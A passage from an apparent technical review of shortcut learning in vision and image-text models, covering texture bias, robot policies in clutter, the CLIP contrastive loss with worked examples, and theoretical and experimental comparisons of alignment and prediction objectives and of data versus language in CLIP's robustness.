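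Part of a drop in performance within a subgroup can have a cause other than shortcut learning. High-grade tumours resemble one another more than tumours in general do, so even a network that recognised the right biology, but imperfectly, would distinguish them less accurately. The two findings are more convincing together than either would be alone.

### Shape against texture

Stratifying works when the data contain enough cases in which the cue and the label disagree. An object's shape and texture rarely conflict, since a thing shaped like a cat nearly always has fur. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues therefore made conflicting images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), a study of convolutional networks (CNNs). Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes some of them, including the silhouette of a cat with an elephant's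 cracked grey skin and a bear made of aluminium cans. People almost always named the shape, whereas four networks tended to go by texture, giving answers such as "elephant" and "can".

Texture is a shortcut if the intended solution is to recognise objects by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* cites evidence that models limited to small local patches can recognise ImageNet objects, and concludes that texture alone could in principle be enough for that dataset. If so, an ordinary ImageNet score would not distinguish a model that relies on texture from one that recognises shape.

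Researchers summarise the results of conflict tests as shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

Shape bias counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 30 of 100 images, the texture in 10 and something else in 60 has a shape bias of 75%, although it recognised fewer than a third of the shapes. The ratio also measures preference rather than ability. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* found people far more shape-biased than networks trained on ImageNet, and gives two possible reasons. People may have a capacity for shape that the networks lack, or the networks may represent shape well enough but give it less weight than texture. In earlier studies it cites, networks trained on images where texture was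 missing or uninformative learned to classify by shape, which favours the second explanation.

Removing the texture from an image directly tests whether a network can recognize shape. A New York University group led by Biyu He, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, ran this test on more than 200 networks of many designs and published the results in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others consisted of many small copies of an object packed together, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape. People and networks then labeled the altered pictures.

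The networks did worse than the people whenever the answer depended on the silhouette alone. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, as He told the press in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026). In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed completely, and called cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window grille" or "chain mail". These wrong answers name things the crosses look like, which makes them more informative than a low score.

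Networks trained on images together with text gave answers much closer to human answers overall than conventional image networks did. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged in isolation. A better overall match with people should therefore not be taken as evidence that a network has stopped relying on local detail.

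*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports a more favourable result, in which recent models, especially vision transformers (networks that let every part of an image influence every other part) and the image-text model CoCa, matched or exceeded human accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a network can name most objects correctly and still depend on details that a silhouette lacks. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, considers the literature split, partly for reasons of method. He argues that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data will not remove it. The *iScience* comparison cannot settle whether architecture is the cause, because its 200 networks differed in both training and design.

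### Robots in cluttered scenes

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a general model and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task. These demonstrations show the right movements but not which parts of the image matter. Xing and colleagues (2025) trace shortcuts in general-purpose policies to training collections that combine many smaller datasets, each with little variety and very different from the others. The scene alone can then indicate which movement to make, so the policy can learn to rely less on the instruction.

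Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, measured how much the success rates of robot policies fall when irrelevant things change. They fine-tuned four robot models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each. In the out-of-distribution test, they kept the tasks the same but added three to five unrelated objects to the table, with random positions and materials. The success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 0.94 to 0.61 at stacking three blocks and from 0.82 to 0.46 at a threading task. Motus was the most robust of the four at stacking, but its success rate still fell from 0.95 to 0.72. The success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller model, fell from 0.75 to 0.18 at a kitchen task.

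The researchers also compared π0.5's attention, the weights with which it combines information from different parts of the image, with regions that a person had marked as relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.170 in the familiar scenes and 0.159 in the cluttered ones. The match was already poor before performance fell, as one would expect if the policy relied on a shortcut. Attention is only indirect evidence, since a high weight on a region does not prove that the region affected the movement. The added objects were new to the policies and did not reverse any particular cue from the demonstrations, so the falls in success show sensitivity to irrelevant surroundings but do not show which features of the old scenes the policies had relied on.

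### When a lower score has another cause

Clutter might also make the task itself harder, for example by getting in the robot's way. But when Sun and colleagues trained π0.5 with an additional loss on its attention, its success rate at stacking in the cluttered scenes was 0.88, so unavoidable difficulty can explain at most a small part of the fall to 0.61.

Most out-of-distribution tests lack such a comparison. Heavily pixelated photographs contain less information about the object, so any observer would make more errors on them. In the camera-trap study, the extra errors on cropped animals at new places could just as easily come from the animals there being darker or more distant as from reliance on leftover scenery. One way to estimate how hard the images are is to test people on them. Another is to train a network on the new kind of data, since its score shows what is achievable without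 a shift.

Sometimes the cue is legitimate context. Real gulls do live near water, so a birdwatcher with a blurred photograph would be right to consider the background. Similarly, X-rays from Mount Sinai in the pneumonia study were more likely to show pneumonia, so using the hospital as a cue improved predictions on the pooled data. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patients are and needs to know which of them are ill, and the hospital cue can't help with that. Whether a drop in accuracy counts against a model therefore depends on where people will use it and what they already know.

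### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Every measure so far except effective robustness needs a suspect. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, try to find associations that nobody has named in advance, in models that rank images by how well they fit a text query. Given a set of pictures of people and the query "person", for example, the procedure has the following steps:

1. A captioning model describes every picture in the set.
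2. A language model extracts the things mentioned, such as "smiling" or "brick wall", and a clustering step merges synonyms.
3. The model under examination ranks the pictures by their fit to the query.
4. The procedure compares how often each thing occurs among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole set, and keeps the differences that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

The captioning model has biases of its own. If it mentions a smile in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain one and a share $\beta$ of those that do not, the expected observed difference is

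$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 10. The measured difference is smaller than the true one but has the same direction, provided that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The derivation assumes that both rates are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. If the captioning model were more likely to detect smiles in the kind of picture that the other model ranks highly, even the direction could be wrong.

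When Apple's image-text model AIMv2 ranked portraits from the FairFace collection for "person", the shares of Asian women, Asian men and smiling people among the top results were 19, 17 and 12 percentage points above their shares in the collection. Parent and colleagues checked 15 associations, from several models, on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction. This suggests that most of them come from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

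They also tested how well the discovered associations predict which pictures a model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 associations, the AUC averaged 0.93 across four datasets. For jewellery, it was also 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method, but it was only 0.56, close to chance, when they used two associations. The AUC measures how well the associations account for a ranking, not what share of them are shortcuts, and a legitimate association would raise it just as much.

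On Waterbirds, the procedure extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent items from the test images. It can therefore list the relevant backgrounds as candidates without any labels, but frequency alone does not establish that a model associates them with a kind of bird. The search can also only find what a caption would mention, so it might have found the source tag on the horse pictures, but probably not the padding at the edges of the aeroplane pictures. Parent and colleagues add that the procedure does not assess whether an association is harmful or relevant in context, and leave that judgement to people.

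## Why might training across modalities help?

Only people can decide which associations are legitimate, and training on captions uses some of that judgement. Someone describing a photograph of a cow usually mentions the cow but not the camera, the image border or most of the grass. A network that learns from such descriptions might therefore rely less on irrelevant details, depending on what the captions contain and how the loss uses them.

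### Alignment and prediction objectives

An alignment objective gives the two halves of a matched pair, such as a photograph and its caption, similar representations. This alone would have a useless solution, in which every input has the same representation and all pairs match perfectly. Researchers call this collapse, and an alignment objective needs some way of preventing it. A prediction objective reconstructs one modality from the other. For $n$ pairs of inputs $x_i$ and $y_i$, typical versions are

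$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big\|f(x_i)-g(y_i)\big\|^2\ \ \text{(without collapse)},\qquad L_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big\|y_i-h(f(x_i))\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are encoders, and $h$ is a decoder, which turns a representation back into an input. Representations are usually much shorter than inputs, so an encoder has to leave out most of the input, and the loss influences what it keeps.

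OpenAI's researchers tried a prediction objective for CLIP before choosing an alignment objective. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), they describe training a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words occurred, regardless of order. Switching from prediction to matching images with captions made learning another four times more efficient. The researchers chose matching for this efficiency, so any benefit against shortcuts was a by-product.

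### One batch through CLIP's loss

CLIP's training takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between their representations, so it is at most 1. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

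The first term is the cross-entropy for picking the right caption for each image, and the second is the cross-entropy for picking the right image for each caption. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. This kind of loss is called contrastive because it compares each correct pair with incorrect ones. The incorrect pairs also prevent collapse, since the model couldn't pick the right caption if all the representations were identical.

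Suppose a batch contains three pictures and their captions, and $\tau$ is 0.1. An encoder that represents both the animal and the scenery might produce these similarities:

| Image | "A cow in a meadow" | "A cow on a beach" | "A sheep in a meadow" | Probability of the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Sheep on grass | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

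For the cow on grass, dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 5, 3 and 3. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 20, so the right caption's probability is 148/188 = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. The loss for each of the other two images is 0.14. The table is symmetric, so picking images for captions gives the same losses, and the loss for the batch is 0.18, compared with 1.10 for guessing.

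An encoder that represents only the scenery cannot distinguish the caption about the cow in a meadow from the one about the sheep. If its similarities are 0.5 where the scenery matches and 0.1 elsewhere, the loss for the batch is 0.48. An encoder that represents only the animal confuses the two cows and also has a loss of 0.48. Scenery alone is therefore not enough to match every caption in this batch, but representing it lowers the loss exactly as much as representing the animal does.

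Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so the model had to match each image to its own caption among 32,767 wrong ones. After training, CLIP can classify images zero-shot, without labelled examples of the task, by comparing an image with texts such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a sheep" and choosing the most similar.

### Reasons to expect fewer shortcuts

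A caption usually contains more information than a class label. Grass may be enough to predict the label "cow", but a large batch in the matching task may contain many pictures with grass, and the network has to tell them apart. Radford and colleagues add that natural language can express, and therefore supervise, far more visual concepts than a fixed list of classes.

Captions also omit visual quirks, such as a mark left by a particular camera. If no text mentions a quirk, representing it does not directly help a model match images with text. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical version of this argument in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, where captions omit some properties of an image and can get others wrong. In their example, an image of a large black cat has the caption "A cat that is red color", which omits size and gives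 the wrong colour. If captions in general have these faults, the best encoders represent only shape.

Cai and colleagues prove that the best encoders depend only on the properties that captions describe reliably, even if other properties correlate with them. The proof applies to a simplified loss that rewards alignment and widely spread representations. This loss may have a different minimum from CLIP's. Depending only on those properties can also be harmful, because an encoder trained on captions that only mention "a bird" may lose the details needed to identify the species.

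The proof also assumes that every property can be recovered exactly from the image, and it describes the best possible encoders rather than the ones that training reaches first. Suppose that horse pictures have a source tag in the corner. Captions would rarely mention the tag, but they would mention the horse, so a network that has not yet learned to recognise horses could reduce its loss by using the tag. A network that learns from captions could therefore prefer available features, as ordinary classifiers do.

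Even useless details may remain in a network's representation. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, contrastive losses give networks no incentive to discard details that only one modality contains. If training rewards neither keeping nor removing a detail, the architecture and the optimiser determine whether it remains.

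Training across modalities may also help because an image and its caption have partly different causes. If someone photographs a cow and writes a caption, a scratched lens affects only the photograph and the writer's habits affect only the caption, but the cow affects both. Information that the two share is therefore more likely to be about the object itself. This is plausible if each modality's peculiarities are independent of the other's, as Cai and colleagues assume. The argument is weaker when something other than the object also affects both.

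### Contrasting examples of the same class

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, proved that matching can reduce reliance on a shortcut in two artificial settings. They compare a pair of linear encoders, trained with a simplified contrastive loss, with a linear classifier trained on labels. They show that, up to a constant factor, the trained encoders give an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ a similarity of about

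$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,z_i\,z'_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance, across the training pairs, between feature $i$ in the image and feature $j$ in the caption.

Their first mechanism is intra-class contrasting, in which two pictures of cows in the same batch serve as wrong answers for each other's captions. The model can tell the pictures apart by differences between the cows, but not by grass that looks much the same everywhere.

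In the mathematical version, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The core feature is $y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The shortcut feature has almost no noise and nearly always equals $y$ in training, but in the test data it is +1 or −1 independently of $y$. The theorems assume that $\sigma$ is at least 1, that the shortcut becomes almost perfectly predictive as the dataset grows, and that inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are training examples.

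Under these assumptions, the classifier trained on labels is right on at most two thirds of the test data, and on at most one third of the examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label. Xue and colleagues take this bound from Sagawa and colleagues' theory of memorisation.

For the matching encoders with $\sigma=1$, the covariances approach

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first entry is $1+\sigma^2$, so greater variation among cows increases the weight of the core feature. The text prompt for "cow" is $(1,0)$, because cows in the test data are equally likely to have either value of the shortcut feature and its average is zero. The image's similarity to this prompt is then

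$$2\,z_{\text{core}}+z_{\text{shortcut}}$$

For a cow on the wrong background, this equals $2(1+\varepsilon)-1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the random variation. It is positive if $\varepsilon$ is above −0.5, which happens in 69% of cases. On cows with the usual background, accuracy is about 93%. Average accuracy over the test distribution is 81%, and no classifier could exceed 85%.

This robustness comes with lower in-distribution accuracy, about 93% for the matching encoders compared with about 99.4% for the supervised classifier. The encoders also still use the shortcut, which has half the weight of the core feature.

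The result depends partly on the prompt. If the prompt described a typical cow from the training data, including the grass, it would be $(1,1)$. The weights would then be 3 and 2, and accuracy on cows with the wrong background would fall from 69% to 63%. The model also represents the core feature as a single number, so whatever distinguishes one cow from another automatically helps distinguish cows from other things. In real images, a difference such as coat colour may help match captions without helping to recognise cows.

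### Sharing features between classes

The second mechanism is inter-class feature sharing. In Xue and colleagues' example, all pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf has a bare tree in the background. Training a classifier on labels does not reward learning about that tree, because it does not help to recognise the wolf. If the caption mentions the tree, a model trained to match images with captions can learn from it that trees need not be green.

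To formalise this, Xue and colleagues arrange the classes in $m$ pairs. Each pair has one core feature, with the value +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and one shortcut feature that is $\alpha$ times as large. In training images of these two classes, the core and shortcut features always have the same sign. Both features also appear in images of all other classes, at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual size and with independent signs. The images and captions contain no noise, and all possible combinations of features occur in the training data.

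With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, the classifier trained on labels is right on less than 60% of test images. Matching reaches 100% if

$$\beta^2 m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2$$

For the same values, this requires more than 1,792 pairs of classes. Each additional class adds a little evidence that the core and shortcut features are independent, and a shortcut ten times as large as the core feature takes a lot of that evidence to overcome. If classes do not share features ($\beta=0$), matching cannot reach 100%. Both methods are perfect on in-distribution data, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference between them.

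### The importance of detailed captions

Both results assume that captions mention everything in the image. Xue and colleagues also analyse captions that omit details. In the first setting, let $\pi$ be the probability that a caption describes the particular cow and not just the category "cow". With $\sigma=1$, the core feature's weight becomes $1+\pi$, while the shortcut's weight remains 1. Accuracy on cows with the wrong background is 69% for $\pi=1$, 63% for $\pi=0.5$ and 50% for $\pi=0$. Describing the grass in detail has almost no effect, because it does not change the covariance between grass and cows.

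In the second setting, captions always mention the feature that determines the class and mention each of the other features with probability $\pi$. Accuracy jumps from at most 50% to 100% when $\pi$ exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.45 with 4,000 pairs of classes and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before. If captions contain only the class, matching has no advantage.

Xue and colleagues argue that training on images alone, with each image contrasted against all others, yields representations similar in structure to those from image-text training. But using them to classify images requires training a classifier on labelled images, which can bring the shortcut back. A model trained with text can classify from a text prompt instead, so part of the benefit in their theory comes from how people use the model after training.

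Xue and colleagues tested their predictions on the task of separating handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In 99.5% of the training images, low digits had a blue background or high digits a red one, in one of three shades. The test images had random colours. The captions were artificial lists of 200 numbers, of which one carried information about the digit and another about the colour. When the captions specified the exact digit often enough, training the model to match images with captions gave higher test accuracy than training it on labels. Making the captions less specific about the digit reduced accuracy considerably, while making them less specific about the shade had little effect. These results agree with the theory, but the captions were much cleaner than real text, since they always indicated the right class.

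Two further datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, consisted of real images. MSCOCO contains captioned everyday scenes, and Conceptual Captions pairs web images with text from the same pages. Xue and colleagues kept CLIP's pretrained encoders fixed and trained small networks on top of them, either to match images with captions or to predict labels. At a given in-distribution accuracy, matching gave higher accuracy than label prediction on six versions of ImageNet. But matching had lower in-distribution accuracy, and the two methods' actual scores on the ImageNet versions were similar. The advantage shrank when the researchers replaced each caption with the class label.

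Both methods started from encoders already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch and stopped treating pairs from the same class as wrong answers. This reduced robustness, as expected if intra-class contrasting improves it. The same change had no evident effect on the small networks, which the researchers attribute to the networks' limited capacity.

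Xue and colleagues present their theory partly as a reply to experiments that attributed CLIP's robustness solely to the variety of its training images. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reach the opposite theoretical conclusion, that CLIP's objective "cannot offer additional robustness". Even in Xue and colleagues' own formulas, the advantage disappears if cows vary as little as grass or if captions never describe the variation, because the animal and the background then have equal weight.

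### When alignment and prediction fail

The advantage can also disappear if the modalities are correlated in a way that is unrelated to the property of interest. In *When to Align, When to Predict*, Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026) work out when such a nuisance correlation prevents each objective from finding that property, which they call the signal.

In their model, each modality contains signal features and nuisance features. A signal feature has variance $\kappa^2$ that both modalities share, plus independent noise with variance $\gamma_x$ in one modality and $\gamma_y$ in the other. Corresponding nuisance features have correlation $\nu$ across the modalities and variance $v_y$ in the target modality, which the network predicts. The encoders are linear, and the representation has as many numbers as there are signal features, so if one of these numbers encodes nuisance, some signal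 is lost.

Alignment here prevents collapse by whitening, which scales the numbers in each representation to variance 1 and makes them uncorrelated. It keeps the features with the highest correlation across modalities, however large or small they are in the input. Prediction keeps the features that do most to reduce the squared reconstruction error, so a highly variable target feature can win a place even if it is hard to predict. Van Assel and colleagues compare signal and nuisance by separation ratios:

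$$\Delta_{\text{align}}=\frac{\kappa^2}{\nu\sqrt{(\kappa^2+\gamma_x)(\kappa^2+\gamma_y)}},\qquad
\Delta_{\text{pred}}=\frac{\kappa^2}{\nu\sqrt{v_y}\,\sqrt{\kappa^2+\gamma_x}}$$

An objective recovers the whole signal if its ratio is above 1. When features differ in strength, the numerator comes from the weakest signal feature and the denominator from the strongest nuisance feature.

Suppose the shared signal has variance 1 and each modality adds noise with variance 0.5, so the signal's correlation across modalities is 1/1.5 = 0.67. Suppose also that the nuisance correlation is only 0.3, but the target's nuisance variance is 9. Alignment keeps the signal because its correlation is higher, with a signal-to-nuisance ratio of 0.67/0.3 = 2.22. Prediction keeps the nuisance because that reduces the squared error by $0.3^2\times 9=0.81$, while keeping the signal reduces it by only 0.67. The ratio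 for prediction is the square root of 0.67/0.81, or 0.91.

Now suppose the nuisance correlation is 0.8 and the target's nuisance variance is 0.5. The nuisance is more strongly correlated across modalities than the signal, so alignment favors the nuisance, with a ratio of 0.83. For prediction, the nuisance contributes only $0.8^2\times 0.5=0.32$, compared with 0.67 for the signal, and the ratio is 1.44. Other combinations of the same values produce the other two regimes.

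| Nuisance correlation | Target nuisance variance | Alignment ratio | Prediction ratio | Which objective recovers the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.85 | both |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2.22 | 0.91 | alignment only |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.44 | prediction only |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.34 | neither |

Van Assel and colleagues draw these regimes as areas of a phase diagram. The boundaries are sharp only if all signal features are equally strong. Otherwise, an objective may recover the stronger features and miss the rest, so "neither" can mean anything from partial recovery to complete failure.

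The direction of prediction also matters, because swapping source and target changes which modality's nuisance variance enters the formula. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee success, since in the first calculation, reconstructing the wrong feature reduces the error more than reconstructing the right one.

### Shortcuts that both modalities contain

These objectives reward a shortcut that appears in both modalities. With a nuisance correlation of 0.8, alignment can still succeed if the shared signal variance exceeds 2, because the signal's correlation across modalities is then above 0.8. With a perfect nuisance correlation, alignment fails however strong the signal is, as long as either modality contains any noise.

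The wrong pairs in CLIP's loss do not solve this problem, because a nuisance that matches within a pair usually differs between pairs, just as the signal does. In the batch of farm animals, "meadow" helps rule out the beach caption the way "cow" helps rule out the sheep. Van Assel and colleagues compared training objectives using linear encoders on artificial data with a target nuisance variance of 50. By their criterion, prediction failed at a nuisance correlation of about 0.14, CLIP-style matching at 0.88, and alignment by whitening at 0.95.

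Text printed inside an image is a simple example of a cue shared across modalities. A word that appears both on a product and in its caption identifies the right pair without requiring the network to recognise the product. *Less is More* (2023) found that the distribution of CLIP's contrastive loss changes markedly when images with text are left out, and concludes that CLIP matches printed words better than visual content. The paper proposes removing images with text from the training data, which removes the shared cue without changing the loss function.

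Objects that usually occur together provide another shortcut. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023), CLIP retrieved a caption that mentioned a bat for a picture of a baseball player with no bat visible. When the researchers edited an object out of an image, CLIP could still retrieve a caption that mentioned it. These selected examples do not show how often the error occurs, but they fit the theory. Baseball scenes often contain bats and their captions often mention them, so associating baseball with bats helps with matching.

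### Tests on images, stars and cells

Van Assel and colleagues tested their predictions on pairs of images from two virtual cameras. The task was to identify an object's shape, and its position was the nuisance. They replaced CLIP's loss with VICReg, an alignment objective that prevents collapse by keeping the numbers in a representation varied and uncorrelated. Alignment did well when the positions in the two images were less closely related and failed when they matched exactly. Prediction showed the opposite pattern, and the two methods were about equal at a nuisance correlation of 0.8. This only partly fits the formulas, in which a higher nuisance correlation also makes prediction worse. Van Assel and colleagues attribute prediction's success at perfect correlation to spare capacity, which let the network keep both shape and position.

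On MSCOCO, Van Assel and colleagues found that networks trained to predict captions from images represented the main object better than networks trained by alignment, by about 10 percentage points. The advantage disappeared as they distorted the images more strongly. OpenAI's researchers had found matching more efficient than prediction, but they measured how quickly a network learned zero-shot classification, whereas Van Assel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the finished representations. The MSCOCO experiment also used small networks and only one run per condition.

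The astronomy tests paired the spectra of stars, from a ground-based survey, with measurements of their brightness over time from one of two space telescopes, Kepler or TESS. With Kepler data, the estimated ratios were 1.08 for alignment and 2.29 for prediction, so both should work. Alignment explained 62% of the variance in the stars' ages, compared with 43% for the spectra alone and 47% for the brightness data. Part of this gain may have come from having more inputs, however, because the aligned representation combined information from both instruments. With TESS data, the theory predicted that neither objective would recover any signal, and no cross-modal method did better than the spectra alone.

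The last test is the closest to the shortcut problem. Biologists had measured gene activity and surface proteins in 90,243 bone-marrow cells, and the task was to identify 44 cell types. The donor, laboratory site and processing batch leave traces in both measurements, much as a hospital's equipment leaves traces in an X-ray. The estimated ratios were 0.52 for alignment and 0.33 for prediction, with partial recovery of the signal. Alignment reached 60.6% accuracy, averaged over cell types, compared with 58.4% for gene activity alone, but this difference was smaller than its variation between runs. Predicting proteins from gene activity reached 57.2%.

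Van Assel and colleagues tried to remove the batch effects by regression, a standard statistical correction. The alignment ratio then fell from 0.67 to 0.52 in the run they examined, because another nuisance related to the batches replaced the first.

Estimating the ratios requires labels for a small sample, often a few hundred pairs. When the researchers replaced the labels with automatically generated clusters, the method falsely detected a shared signal in the TESS data. Pairing the data reveals what the modalities share, but someone still has to specify which shared information matters.

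### What the linear theory leaves out

The formulas assume that signal and nuisance are uncorrelated within each modality. A nuisance in this model can displace the signal, but it can't predict it the way grass predicts cows. Xue and colleagues' model includes that kind of correlation. If both effects are present, alignment will usually keep features that mix animal and scenery, a case the four regimes do not describe.

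The limit on capacity is also artificial. A real representation may have room for both the animal and the scenery, as the experiment with two cameras suggests. The theory describes the best solution for unlimited data, so it does not cover features that a network learns early because they are more available, or exceptions that it memorises from a finite dataset. Van Assel and colleagues note that their guarantees do not extend to nonlinear networks, although their experiments indicate that these networks fail in similar ways.

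Finally, recovering the signal does not determine which features a later classifier will use. If a representation encodes both the cow and the meadow, a prompt that mentions only the cow may give the meadow less weight, but a classifier trained on labelled pictures of cows in meadows could still rely on the meadow.

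## Is the robustness of image-text models due to language or to data?

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on seven datasets of familiar kinds of object, including sketches, artworks and photographs from unusual angles. ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet model, made five times as many errors on these datasets as on ImageNet's test images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other datasets by up to 75%.

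Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the text prompts with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's representations with ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other datasets fell slightly. The researchers wondered whether the gain came from exploiting spurious correlations in ImageNet, but wrote that they had no confident answer.

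The comparison could not reveal why CLIP was more robust, because CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in at least five ways:

- It learned from 400 million images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million.
- Its images came from the wider web and were more varied.
- It learned from captions, where earlier models learned from class labels.
- At test time, it compared images with text prompts.
- Its loss was contrastive.

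Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each of these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Dataset size was the easiest to rule out, because earlier experiments had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on ImageNet and on the other tests together. This leaves effective robustness about the same, since it measures how far a model's accuracy on the other tests exceeds that of ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score.

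### The same images with labels or captions

Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels to compare the two. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The text is whatever the photographer wrote, such as the title "A Phone Call at Night" for a picture of a payphone. For 94% of the images, the text includes the class name.

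Fang and colleagues trained the same image encoder, a version of ResNet-50, either on the labels with cross-entropy or on the text with CLIP's loss. They tested the models on ImageNet and several related datasets. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

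| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Class name in a template, all images | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

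Training on captions gave much lower accuracy than training on labels for the same number of images, so a fair comparison requires label-trained models with similar ImageNet scores. The closest were those trained on 30% and 40% of the images. The caption-trained model scored between them on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches, and above both on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no consistent advantage, and none of these models came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

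For the last row of the table, Fang and colleagues kept CLIP's loss but replaced each caption with a template such as "A photo of a payphone", which contains no more information than the label. This model did slightly better than the label-trained one on ImageNet but worse on all four other datasets, so the contrastive loss alone did not make it more robust either.

To test whether 463,622 captions were too few to learn what words mean, Fang and colleagues started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

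The strength of this design is that both groups of models were trained on the same images, so differences in the images cannot hide or imitate an effect of language. However, the caption-trained models made 32 passes through the data and the label-trained models made 90, and the two groups used different optimisers. A more serious limitation is that all the images come from ImageNet, so the experiment cannot show what captions contribute when the images are more varied. It is also a weak test of Xue and colleagues' theory, because the theory predicts an advantage only if captions describe how members of a class differ, and titles like "A Phone Call at Night" often do not.

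### Varied images with little language

Fang and colleagues' second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models. The experiment tested whether a network could get the same robustness from these images with very little use of the text.

Fang and colleagues started from an encoder that another group had trained on the images alone with SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to pick out the matching copy among copies of other images. They then created labels by searching the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. They kept only the 1,694,125 images (11.4% of the set) whose text contained exactly one class name. Finally, they fine-tuned the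 encoder on these images as an ordinary classifier.

This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the out-of-distribution tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models therefore had about the same effective robustness, although the classifier had no text encoder and used text only to look up class names.

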